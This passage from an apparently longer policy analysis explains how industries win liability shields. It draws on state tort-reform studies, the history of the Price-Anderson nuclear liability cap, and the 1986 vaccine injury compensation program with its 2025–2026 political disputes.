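Limits on liability arrive in waves, which neither lobbying nor the public interest easily explains. States passed many in the mid-1970s, more in the mid-1980s and another batch in the early 2000s. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full award from any one of several defendants. According to Campbell and colleagues, the share of states that had restricted it rose from 15% in 1983–84 to 61% in 1987–88. The political power of businesses and doctors does not grow that quickly.

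Liability insurance had become more expensive, and doctors, manufacturers and others told legislators that a surge in lawsuits had raised their premiums and threatened their survival. Some researchers also blamed lawsuits, but others blamed falling interest rates, because insurers charge more when they earn less on their investments. An insurance crisis can therefore lead legislatures to limit lawsuits even if lawsuits did not cause it.

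Famous verdicts may also lead legislatures to limit liability. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over the design of the Ford Pinto, a small car. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million before a California appeals court ruled on the case in 1981. Miceli and Stone count twelve states that capped punitive damages between 1985 and 1989, and only one between 1990 and 1993. In 1994, a jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to a woman burned by McDonald's coffee, which the judge reduced to $480,000. Seven states adopted caps from 1995 to 1998.

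That sequence is suggestive, but Republicans also made large gains in state elections in November 1994. *What Drives the Passage of Damage Caps?* (Klick and Sharkey 2009) tested whether jury awards lead to caps and, according to Matter and Stutzer, found no statistical relationship. A comparison between states might miss the effect of a verdict that made the news in every state at once.

Legislative procedure can also help a shield pass. Bills about lawsuits normally go to a judiciary committee, where lawyers in the legislature can weaken or block them. A bill that goes to a committee responsible for energy or health may meet fewer opponents with a stake in litigation. Sponsors can attach a shield to a bill that Congress is very reluctant to reject, such as one that funds the armed forces. Opponents then have to strip out the shield or defeat the whole bill. Congress passed the 2005 shield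 for emergency medical products as part of a defence spending bill.

### Six features for comparing industries

Together, these accounts suggest six features that should affect an industry's chances.

| Feature | Why it should matter | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A credible threat to stop supplying | Legislators fear losing the product | Companies that have already left the market; insurers that refuse cover |
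| Benefits the state itself wants | Officials have their own reason to support the industry | Government purchases, military uses, public-health programmes |
| The strength of organised opponents | Future victims cannot organise, so someone else has to oppose the bill for them | Lawyers who earn a lot from suing the industry; active victims' groups |
| Substitute compensation for victims | It reduces the harm to victims and weakens the case against the shield | A fund or compulsory insurance in the same law |
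| A triggering event | It makes legislators act now | An attack, an epidemic, a huge verdict or a jump in premiums shortly before the vote |
| The bill that carried the shield | Opponents find a small part of a large, urgent bill harder to stop | A separate bill, or a few pages in a bigger one; the committee that handled it |

Some features of an industry matter only in combination, so adding them up to get a score would be a mistake. For example, a threat to stop selling a product has little force if nobody in government wants the product. Compensation is the hardest feature to interpret. Offering it should make a shield easier to pass, but an industry with weak opponents has no need to offer any, so the easiest victories may come without it. A triggering event can also work against the industry, since legislators may want to make companies pay more after a deadly accident.

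### Which states limited lawsuits

State law offers a better test than federal law because 50 legislatures have faced similar choices. Even nearby states have chosen very differently. Florida adopted limits on liability aggressively while South Carolina did almost nothing, and Idaho and Wyoming differed in the same way. According to Deng and Zanjani, all but seven states had restricted joint and several liability at some point by 2005, but only 13 had passed a general cap on damages for losses such as pain and suffering.

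| Study | Laws and period | What went with adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Eight changes to liability rules, 1969–1990 | For direct limits on damages, Republican control and conservative senators; for most changes, more lawyers per person |
| Deng and Zanjani | Four limits on liability, 1971–2005 | More litigation; Republican control; one party holding both the legislature and the governorship; conservative Democrats |
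| Matter and Stutzer | Five limits on malpractice suits, 1980–2008 | More Republican legislators; a Republican governor; fewer women in the legislature |
| Miceli and Stone | Caps on punitive damages, 1981–2007 | Higher spending on courts; more legal jobs; conservative residents; lower output per person |

Most of this research uses hazard models, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. In this case, "survival" means going another year without passing the law. Matter and Stutzer's version is

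λ(t, x) = λ₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here λ is the rate at which states without the law pass it at time t. The baseline rate λ₀ is common to all states, x stands for a state's characteristics, and β measures how much each one affects the rate. They found that a Republican governor raised the rate by about 46%. If 5% of the remaining states would otherwise have passed the law in a given year, about 7.3% would pass it with Republican governors. Each additional percentage point of Republicans in the legislature raised the rate by about 2%.

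The studies disagree about whether lawsuits lead legislatures to limit liability. Deng and Zanjani found that litigation, measured by insurers' liability losses, the number of tort cases and the number of lawyers, was the most important and consistent predictor of these limits. Matter and Stutzer found no link between doctors' liability risk and malpractice limits. The results may differ because Matter and Stutzer looked only at medicine and used a single estimate of each state's risk from 1983, which could not reflect a later surge in claims.

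Campbell and colleagues found that states with more lawyers had more limits on liability, which is hard to reconcile with the interest-group account if lawyers block such limits. They suggest that lawyers may profit from any change in the law, since clients need advice about it. Another possibility is that more lawyers bring more lawsuits, which then provoke a backlash. Doctors do not fit the account either, because states with more doctors per person passed fewer limits. A group's size may be a poor measure of its political power.

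The evidence on party is more consistent, but it applies only partly to Congress. Democrats controlled both houses when Congress passed the nuclear shield in 1957 and the small-aircraft shield in 1994. The state laws in these studies mostly protect defendants in general, or all doctors, so they draw support from a broad coalition and threaten a large part of lawyers' income. A shield for one industry has fewer natural supporters, but it may also threaten less of that income, especially if few people have yet sued the industry. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, so a party with a narrow majority usually cannot pass one alone.

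The data also end by 2008, so they don't cover later changes such as Florida's 2023 overhaul of its liability laws. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such changes, calls that overhaul a landmark.

### Why the failures matter

Studying only the industries that won shields can mislead, because the industries that lost may have done the same things. Suppose 40 industries ask Congress for a shield and ten succeed. Nine of the ten winners had threatened to stop supplying their product, but so had 27 of the 30 losers. The success rate is therefore 25% both for the 36 industries that made the threat (9 won) and for the 4 that did not (1 won). The threat made no difference, though it would look decisive to someone who studied only the winners.

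The state studies reduce this problem by including states that never passed a given law. Miceli and Stone also excluded ten states that had no real decision to make because their constitutions prohibited caps or their courts already refused to award punitive damages. A similar study of industries would compare those that won shields with others that faced serious liability and asked for protection but did not get it, and would exclude those that nobody was likely to sue.

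Even that comparison would miss industries that wanted a shield but never asked because they expected to lose. The sample would also be small. Matter and Stutzer had 92 instances of states passing limits, whereas Congress has passed only a handful of major shields for particular industries, too few to separate the effects of six features statistically. A threat to leave the market also looks more credible in hindsight, once Congress has given in to it, so the fairest evidence of its credibility is what companies and insurers were doing before the vote.

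## How nuclear power won its liability cap

In 1954, Congress ended the federal government's monopoly on nuclear technology so that private companies could build and run power plants under licence. The companies held back, mainly because one bad accident could cost more than they could insure against or pay themselves.

Insurers had also refused to cover firms that made nuclear material for the government during the Second World War, so the government often promised in its contracts to bear the losses itself. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces the later statute to those contracts. Brown wrote the history for a group of energy contractors, whom the statute protects.

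A joint committee of the House and Senate held hearings in 1956 and 1957. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on the law, described the utilities and equipment makers who testified as showing a "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on their liability. Their threat to stay out was fairly believable. General Electric, which testified, would have been risking all its assets for what was then a small line of business, much like the valve supplier in the economic model. Even after many insurers pooled their capacity, they could offer only $60 million of cover.

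In March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, a study of severe reactor accidents. In the worst case it examined, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. WASH-740 described such an accident as very unlikely, but the available insurance would have covered less than 1% of the damage.

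The Price-Anderson Act became law that September. A reactor's owner had to buy the full $60 million of insurance that insurers would sell, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond that. The $560 million cap was 8% of the worst-case property damage. Congress had set it by adding a round number to the available insurance, so it had little to do with the harm an accident might cause.

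### How the industry's money replaced the government's

The first version of the law was to last ten years, according to *Accidents and Bookies* in the Environmental Law Reporter. Congress expected the government's indemnity to become unnecessary as private insurance grew, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The indemnity ended for large reactors, but the liability cap remains.

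In 1965, Congress extended the law to 1977 and provided that each extra dollar of private insurance would reduce the government's share by a dollar. It passed another extension in 1974, but President Ford vetoed it over a clause that let Congress block the law from taking effect. Ford approved of the rest, and a revised version passed in 1975.

That version extended the law to 1987 and created an industry pool. If an accident cost more than the plant's insurance would cover, the owners of all large reactors would contribute up to $5 million per reactor. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. The cap stayed at $560 million, although a federal study that supporters relied on had forecast $1.7 billion of damage from a major accident at a fairly small reactor.

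While the cap was fixed at $560 million, each new reactor reduced the government's share by $5 million. The pool reached $400 million in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. With $160 million of insurance, this covered the whole cap. After that, each new reactor raised the cap instead.

| Date | Private insurance | Industry pool | Government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
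| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

The pool could replace the government because so many reactors contributed to it. With only five reactors, each would have had to contribute $80 million to raise the same $400 million. Trout takes the nuclear scheme as a model for frontier AI developers, but there are far fewer developers than reactors to share a loss.

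The next renewal took longer. Five committees worked on it, and the law lapsed for a year. In August 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster, President Reagan signed an extension to 2002. The delay did little damage to the industry, because existing plants keep their protection for as long as they operate. Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the cap from about $715 million to more than $7 billion. According to Brown, Congress also considered withdrawing the indemnity from government contractors in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. It added civil and criminal penalties instead.

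The law lapsed twice more for new plants before an energy bill extended it to 2025. In a draft of their 2021 report, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended 10 more years. Congress added 40 years in a 2024 spending bill, so the law, first passed for a decade, can now protect new reactors until the end of 2065.

The 1957 arrangement also still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts. Their liability is still capped at $560 million, and the government pays whatever their insurance does not cover, up to that amount. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors. It would need no more than $74 million of insurance, so the government could have to pay $486 million or more. Congress has kept the indemnity for some of the newest designs, whose makers can again argue that insurers have little experience with them.

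### Who would pay for an accident today

Suppose an accident at a large reactor does $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for this cover at about $1.5 million a year per site. The other $4.5 billion comes from the pool of 95 reactors, at about $47 million per reactor. Because the law limits contributions to $24.7 million per reactor per year, collecting the money takes two years. A federal court must approve a plan for which claims are paid first before payments exceed 15% of the available funds.

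If the damage is $20 billion, the owner of each reactor pays the maximum of $158 million plus a 5% surcharge. Together with the insurance, this raises $16.3 billion. Congress then decides whether to pay the remaining $3.7 billion, and the law does not specify where that money would come from. Because yearly payments are capped, the owners would need more than six years to pay their share.

A nuclear accident could plausibly cause damage above the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that plant owners had prepared when renewing their licences. For the most severe accidents, the projected economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion.

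The pool guarantees money for victims but does little to reward an individual owner for being careful. In the $5 billion example, the reactor that caused the accident contributes the same $47 million as every other reactor, or about 1% of the damage. In the economic model, an owner facing that bill would skip many worthwhile precautions. But sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch one another, and they created an inspection body, which a later section covers.

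### What the Supreme Court accepted in exchange

In 1973, an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two plants Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. To bring the case, they had to show that the law was harming them, so they argued that Duke would probably not finish the plants without the cap. This was also the industry's main argument for it. The trial judge agreed, but relied heavily on what company officials had told Congress in the 1950s and 1975, so the finding is only modest evidence that the industry needed the cap.

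The judge struck down the cap in 1977. He found that it bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return. He also objected that it made accident victims bear a cost of producing power that benefited everyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Burger conceded that any figure for the cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought it enough that damage above the cap was very unlikely and that Congress had promised to respond if it occurred. He also rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, saying that it left the licensing process intact and that a utility would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" from its own accident.

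The Court found that victims received a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit. They had an assured fund of $560 million, whereas an ordinary defendant might run out of money early. Congress had also committed itself to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after a larger disaster. Because defences would be waived after a severe release, victims would need to prove only their losses and that the radiation had caused them. The Court doubted that the Constitution required any substitute, but did not need to settle the question.

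This standard was easy to meet. The fund could be much smaller than the harm, and the promise did not oblige a future Congress to pay any particular amount. The waiver also depends on regulators declaring an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which they have never done, even after the worst accident at an American power plant.

### Three Mile Island

That accident came nine months after the ruling, in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, some of whom sent back unused money. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last case ended in 2003. The insurers spent about $71 million in total, $42 million on claims and $29 million on expenses.

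This was well within the plant's insurance, so neither the industry pool nor the government had to pay. No American accident since has exceeded the first layer of cover. The scheme has paid modest claims, some of them quickly, but nobody has seen how the pool would work after a disaster.

The accident also supports Burger's point about the utility's own losses. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on liability. Even complete immunity from lawsuits would have left the owner with a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. That incentive is probably weaker now, because the NRC responded to the accident by requiring owners to insure the cleanup of their own sites, currently for at least $1.06 billion.

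### Unlimited liability in Japan, exposed suppliers in India

Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but it protects suppliers by channelling liability to the operator. Brown lists Finland, Germany and Switzerland as other countries with unlimited liability.

In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, a broader measure than the $90 billion of harm to the public mentioned earlier. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay on its own, so the government provided money and took control of the company in 2012. Unlimited liability did not avoid the judgment-proof problem, but it still left shareholders with much more to lose than an American owner, whose contribution is capped. We cannot tell from one accident whether it made Japanese operators more careful.

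India chose almost the opposite arrangement in 2010. It capped an operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, about $170 million, but let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. *SHANTI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls this exposure a key reason foreign reactor makers were reluctant to enter the Indian market. India's restrictions on private companies' role in nuclear power were another obstacle.

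India's parliament passed a replacement, the SHANTI Act, in December 2025. It would let an operator recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the accident deliberately. The older laws apply until the government brings the new one into force, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

The new caps depend on a reactor's heat output. The limit doubles to 30 billion rupees, about $330 million, for reactors above 3,600 megawatts. It stays at 15 billion for those between 1,500 and 3,600 megawatts and falls for smaller ones. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the government covers damage above the operator's cap, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or about $400 million. That total is one-fortieth of the American cap. ThePrint's *The enhanced powers of govt under SHANTI Bill & what's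 changed* reports that the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor called the operators' cap too low, and that the government refused to send the bill to a parliamentary panel.

Japan built dozens of reactors without capping operators' liability, while India capped it and still struggled to attract foreign suppliers. Two countries are not much evidence, but they suggest that protecting suppliers from liability did more to get plants built than capping operators' liability.

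### Nuclear power on the six features

| Feature | Nuclear power in 1957 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A credible threat to stop supplying | Suppliers refused to start, and insurers offered only $60 million | Strong |
| Benefits the state itself wants | Congress had opened the industry to private companies and wanted them to build plants | Strong |
| The strength of organised opponents | Lawyers had no income from reactor accidents to protect, and there were no victims to organise | Weak |
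| Substitute compensation for victims | Compulsory insurance and a government indemnity | Strong up to the cap |
| A triggering event | No accident, but private investment had stalled | Moderate |
| The bill that carried the shield | A separate bill, handled by a committee responsible for atomic energy | Moderate |

The suppliers' threat carried weight because the government had an interest in nuclear power. That interest also meant Congress could have had federal agencies build the plants, but doing so would have reversed the policy of 1954.

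Conditions were less favourable to the industry by 1988. Environmental groups had organised, the public had seen two serious accidents, and existing plants would have kept their protection without a new law. Opponents still could not remove the cap, but Congress raised it tenfold and made the industry responsible for funding it. That fits Peltzman's prediction that an industry facing more resistance will settle for a smaller favour.

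## How vaccine makers won protection, and the campaign to remove it

Reactor makers had threatened not to enter their market, but vaccine makers had been selling vaccines for decades when Congress protected them in 1986, and some had already stopped.

The trouble was mainly over DTP, a combined shot against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole killed pertussis bacteria and often caused fever. Some parents also blamed it for seizures and permanent brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary spread that fear. Whooping cough had once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants. Vaccination had cut deaths to about 12 a year, so few parents had seen the disease.

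Plaintiffs filed nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The last one, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop giving boosters and save doses for the most vulnerable babies, according to the news organisation ProPublica, and the price that public clinics paid per dose rose 5,000% in five years.

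Lederle had an interest in giving Congress a frightening estimate. The departures were harder to fake because they happened before the vote and cost the companies sales. Other vaccine makers told Congress they were struggling to get liability insurance and might leave too.

### One bill for parents, doctors and manufacturers

Parents who blamed DTP for their children's injuries founded Dissatisfied Parents Together in 1982. They wanted a safer vaccine and money for their children's care. Winning that money in court was slow and expensive. Children's doctors wanted a steady supply of vaccine. *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Compensation Act*, an article in the journal Pediatrics, said the national immunization programme had "almost fallen into shambles". The manufacturers wanted as few lawsuits as possible, but the American Academy of Pediatrics told a Senate committee in 1985 that it could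 accept continued lawsuits against them, provided that federal law made courts take account of official judgments about safety.

A no-fault fund offered something to parents, doctors and manufacturers. Parents would no longer have to prove fault to be compensated, and could still reject the fund's decision and sue. Congress also ordered health officials to promote vaccines with fewer side effects and required doctors and manufacturers to report bad reactions. People with a claim against a doctor or manufacturer would have to try the fund first, and manufacturers gained several new defences against any later lawsuits.

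The fund also helped the vaccination campaign. Some parents were already refusing shots, and officials feared that more would refuse if injured children were not compensated. Makers of guns and small planes had no such reason to want a fund, since compensating victims would not attract buyers. This probably explains much of why vaccine makers accepted a fund and those industries did not.

Congress put the scheme into a large package of health bills that also let drug companies export medicines American regulators had not yet approved, which the Reagan administration wanted. President Reagan signed the package in November 1986 despite serious reservations about the vaccine fund. The fund had no money until December 1987, when he signed a budget bill that taxed each dose. The manufacturers' main protection did not take effect until Congress had passed that tax.

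### How a claim works

Suppose a child has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. Her parents file a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. A special master, an official of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims who decides cases without a jury, looks up the reaction in the Vaccine Injury Table. The Table lists the vaccines the fund covers, the injuries it recognizes for each, and how soon after the shot each injury must appear. Her reaction matches an entry, so her parents don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government has to pay unless it shows that something else caused the reaction. For an injury outside the Table, the parents would have to prove causation, but still not fault.

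The fund pays for medical care, special education and lost earnings. It pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but no punitive damages. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and has never raised them. If they had kept up with inflation, each would be roughly $750,000 today. The fund also pays the family's lawyers, even when a reasonable claim fails, and the lawyers may not take a share of the award.

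If the parents accept the award, they give up their right to sue. If they reject it, or the case takes too long, they can sue the manufacturer, but only on some grounds.

| Claim against the manufacturer | Can it succeed? |
|---|---|
| The company made the dose badly | Yes |
| The company gave inadequate warnings | Rarely. A company that followed federal rules and warned the doctor is generally safe, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of negligence or fraud |
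| The company should have used a safer design | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2011 |
| Punitive damages | Only if the company broke federal rules, committed fraud or illegally withheld information |

Hundreds of plaintiffs have brought failure-to-warn claims against Merck over its vaccine for human papillomavirus (HPV). A federal judge ruled for Merck in March 2025, and the plaintiffs appealed.

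The tax that finances the fund originally varied with each vaccine's estimated risk. *Vaccine compensation*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, lists the rates per dose: $4.56 for DTP, 6 cents for a shot against diphtheria and tetanus alone, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, and 29 cents for polio. The difference between the first two rates suggests that Congress expected the pertussis component to cause nearly all the injuries from DTP. In 1997 Congress stopped basing the tax on risk, and the rate is now 75 cents for each disease that a shot prevents.

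Neither version gives a company much reason to make its own product safer. A manufacturer whose vaccine injures twice as many children as its competitor's pays the same tax per dose. Even the original rates were the same, $4.56, for the old pertussis vaccine and a newer one with fewer side effects, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. The fees for the government's nuclear indemnity had the same flaw.

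The scheme made vaccines cheaper. Lederle cut its DTP price from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and credited the fund and a drop in lawsuits for every cut, according to Pink Sheet. Including the tax, buyers paid $9.97, 13% less than before. If Lederle's explanation is right, the threat of lawsuits had been adding about $6 to the price of each dose.

### The ruling on safer designs

In April 1992, a six-month-old girl named Hannah Bruesewitz received a DTP shot made by Lederle. She began having seizures within 24 hours, had more than 100 in the next month, and still had a seizure disorder and developmental problems as a teenager. Her parents filed a claim with the fund in 1995. The law normally gives a special master 240 days to decide, but the special master did not reject the claim until December 2002. The fund still paid $126,800 for the family's legal fees and costs.

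In 2005, the parents sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the company should have sold a vaccine with a safer design. The case depended on a sentence in the 1986 Act that frees manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a practical alternative design would have prevented it.

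In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing if the parents were right. He also pointed out that the Act mentions defects in manufacturing and warnings but not in design. And he argued that taxing vaccines while still allowing design suits "would hardly coax manufacturers back into the market".

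Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress had meant to allow some lawsuits over vaccine design. She warned that the ruling created "a regulatory vacuum" in which nobody made manufacturers keep up with scientific advances. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell, which is different from regularly checking whether its maker could now produce a better one. Scalia replied that the Act already orders officials to promote safer vaccines and monitor side effects, and that the FDA can revoke a vaccine's licence.

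The undisclosed $10 million technique in the economic model poses the same problem. The problem is less serious for vaccines because federal researchers can look for safer designs themselves.

The justices also disagreed about how much manufacturers had paid for their protection. Sotomayor suggested that demand for vaccines barely falls when prices rise, which would let companies pass the tax on to buyers. Scalia called this unsupported speculation, but it is plausible because states require many of these shots for school.

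Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with Scalia about the result, cited a government figure that 99.8% of successful claimants accept their awards. Design suits would therefore come mainly from people whose claims the fund had rejected. There could have been many such suits, because more than 5,000 families claimed in the 2000s that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters tried a set of test cases, considered more than 900 medical articles and found in every case that vaccines had not caused the autism. If the Court had allowed design suits, those families could have asked juries around the country to decide otherwise.

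### Did lawsuits lead to a better pertussis vaccine?

The newer, acellular pertussis vaccine contains a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells, and it causes fewer fevers and other reactions. Japan began using one in 1981. American regulators approved it for toddlers' later doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996. Wyeth stopped making the old DTP vaccine in 1998.

Defenders of the shield can point out that vaccine makers switched to a milder vaccine after Congress protected them. Critics can answer that companies developed it because of the lawsuits of the 1980s, and that the United States began using a milder vaccine ten years after Japan.

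The timing does not settle the argument, because manufacturers could not be sure until 2011 that the Act barred design suits, so they made the change under some threat of liability. The federal government also helped pay for large trials of the new vaccines in Sweden and Italy, which may have mattered more than lawsuits. This funding partly supports Scalia's view that public research can replace liability as a source of better designs, but the evidence comes from a single product. The economist Amy Finkelstein's study of vaccine research, covered in a later section, is a more systematic test.

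The danger alleged in the lawsuits may not have been real. Later research did not confirm that the old vaccine caused lasting brain damage, and scientists traced some of the most severe childhood epilepsies to genetic mutations. In the mid-1990s, health officials removed seizure disorders from the Table. The acellular vaccine's protection wears off sooner than the old vaccine's, which has contributed to a return of whooping cough. Scalia had written that the safest design "is not always the best one". A jury considering one disabled child would have had trouble properly weighing outbreaks 20 years later.

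### What the fund has paid

The fund has awarded about $5 billion for some 12,300 claims since 1988, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That averages about $400,000 per claim. From 2006 to 2023, the fund compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed. That rate is only a rough guide to how often vaccines cause injuries, because the Table is designed to favor claimants in doubtful cases, while some injured people never file.

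The programme has been slow for most of its history. *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, described its difficulty in settling claims quickly. By March 2000, 5,773 people had filed claims, according to a paper by Davenport. The workload grew after the fund began covering flu vaccine in 2005, which brought in many adults, and again when officials added shoulder injuries to the Table in 2017. The law still allows only eight special masters, and bills to add more have failed. Government lawyers also contest many claims, so a process Congress meant to be quick and informal can resemble an ordinary lawsuit.

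Congress could have afforded higher limits and more special masters. By a federal budget estimate, the fund held up to $4.8 billion in 2025, almost as much as it had paid out in its whole history. Instead, inflation has eroded the payments for pain and suffering and for deaths. The 2011 ruling also confirmed that manufacturers' protection was broader than the parents who supported the Act may have expected.

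### Kennedy's plans

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary in 2025, has long argued that the shield leaves companies with no incentive to make safe products. In an interview released on June 30, 2025, he said he had assigned a team to overhaul the fund. He accused government lawyers of protecting the fund's money instead of helping injured people, and wanted it to pay whenever the cause of an injury was in doubt. He also repeated the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism and suggested, without evidence, that they might cause diabetes, narcolepsy and other conditions.

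A more generous fund could have an effect similar to repeal. Lifetime care for a child with severe autism can cost tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million each, 240 awards would use up the fund's entire $4.8 billion. Under current law, a claimant can sue if the fund runs short and misses an instalment of an award, although the bar on design claims would presumably still apply. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, warned that adding autism and other common conditions to the Table would "bankrupt the program" and could end vaccine manufacturing in the United States.

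Kennedy would have to go through a formal rulemaking process to add injuries, and opponents could challenge the result in court. It is less clear whether he could remove a vaccine from the Table. ProPublica reported that he had that power, but the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) found no explicit authority for it in the statute. If he removed the flu vaccine, people who blamed it for an injury could sue its manufacturer directly. The manufacturer might still owe the tax, because only Congress can repeal it.

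By May 2026, Kennedy's department had not formally changed the Table, and in October the Table still covered 16 types of vaccine. Kennedy had removed two members of the commission that advises on the fund. That month he started a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, with a new clinic for patients and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. More reports might help him argue for adding injuries to the Table, though vaccination does not necessarily cause the problems that follow it.

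### The childhood schedule

The fund's coverage also depends on what the CDC recommends. When the CDC recommends a new vaccine for routine use in children, the health secretary has two years to add it to the Table, and the addition takes effect once Congress taxes the vaccine. The CDC normally relies on a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in 2025 and chose replacements.

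In January 2026, the CDC stopped recommending that all children get six vaccines, including the flu vaccine. It recommended them only for children at higher risk or after a discussion between parents and a doctor. The panel had not voted on the change. Kennedy claimed that doctors who departed from the CDC's recommendations would lose their protection from lawsuits. He did not explain why, and the statute ties that protection to the Table.

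The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees. The government appealed only the block on the appointees, so the schedule remains suspended while the case continues (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had justified blocking the appointees. News reports showed no decision by November.

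President Trump has since signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. In California, a group of states is pursuing a separate challenge to the administration's changes.

The panel had not met between the ruling and the October hearing. While it cannot meet, new vaccines lack their usual route to a recommendation, and therefore to liability protection. Makers of the existing 16 types keep their protection, but a company deciding whether to develop another childhood vaccine now has to consider that it might have to sell the vaccine without protection.

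### The repeal bill

Republican Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026) on February 11, 2026. The bill would let people sue without going to the fund first and would repeal the manufacturers' special defences, including the one that bars suits over vaccine design. The fund would remain as an alternative, but nobody could collect from both the fund and a lawsuit. The bill would also remove Covid-19 vaccines from a separate shield for emergency products.

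Manufacturers would still finance the fund through the tax while also facing lawsuits. Their liability would vary by state. Before 1986, some state courts exempted whole classes of drugs and vaccines from design-defect claims, while others made the manufacturer show in each case that no better design was practical.

Paul called the present system "cronyism", and Lee argued that it denies people their constitutional right to a jury trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, said changing the system would "threaten continued patient access" to vaccines. It also said the programme "doesn't shield manufacturers from liability", which is hard to reconcile with a Supreme Court ruling that bars all claims over vaccine design. Supporters of repeal also exaggerate when they say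 the companies face no accountability, because people can still sue over bad batches and, in some cases, inadequate warnings.

PhRMA's warning doesn't prove that any company would leave, but the market is still so concentrated that a single departure could again cause a shortage. One company makes chickenpox vaccine, and two or three make the shots for each of more than a dozen other diseases. An experienced manufacturer might also expect juries to be less sympathetic to it than scientists are, given what happened in the 1980s.

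The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its health committee, with no sign of further action. Representative Paul Gosar's companion bill in the House, the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act*, started with 28 cosponsors, all Republicans. An earlier version had 30, according to *Hageman Cosponsors Bill to Hold Manufacturers Accountable for Vaccine Injuries* (Harriet Hageman's office, 2024), so Kennedy's appointment did not bring a rush of new supporters. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

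### Vaccines on the six features

| Feature | Vaccines in 1986 | Strength | What had changed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible threat to stop supplying | Two of three DTP makers had left, and others struggled to get insurance | Strong | Still credible, because few companies make each vaccine |
| Benefits the state itself wants | Vaccines protect whole communities, and public clinics buy them | Strong | The health secretary disputes the benefits of some vaccines |
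| The strength of organised opponents | Lawyers were filing more than 200 suits a year, but parents' groups wanted a fund | Moderate | Critics of vaccines hold senior government posts |
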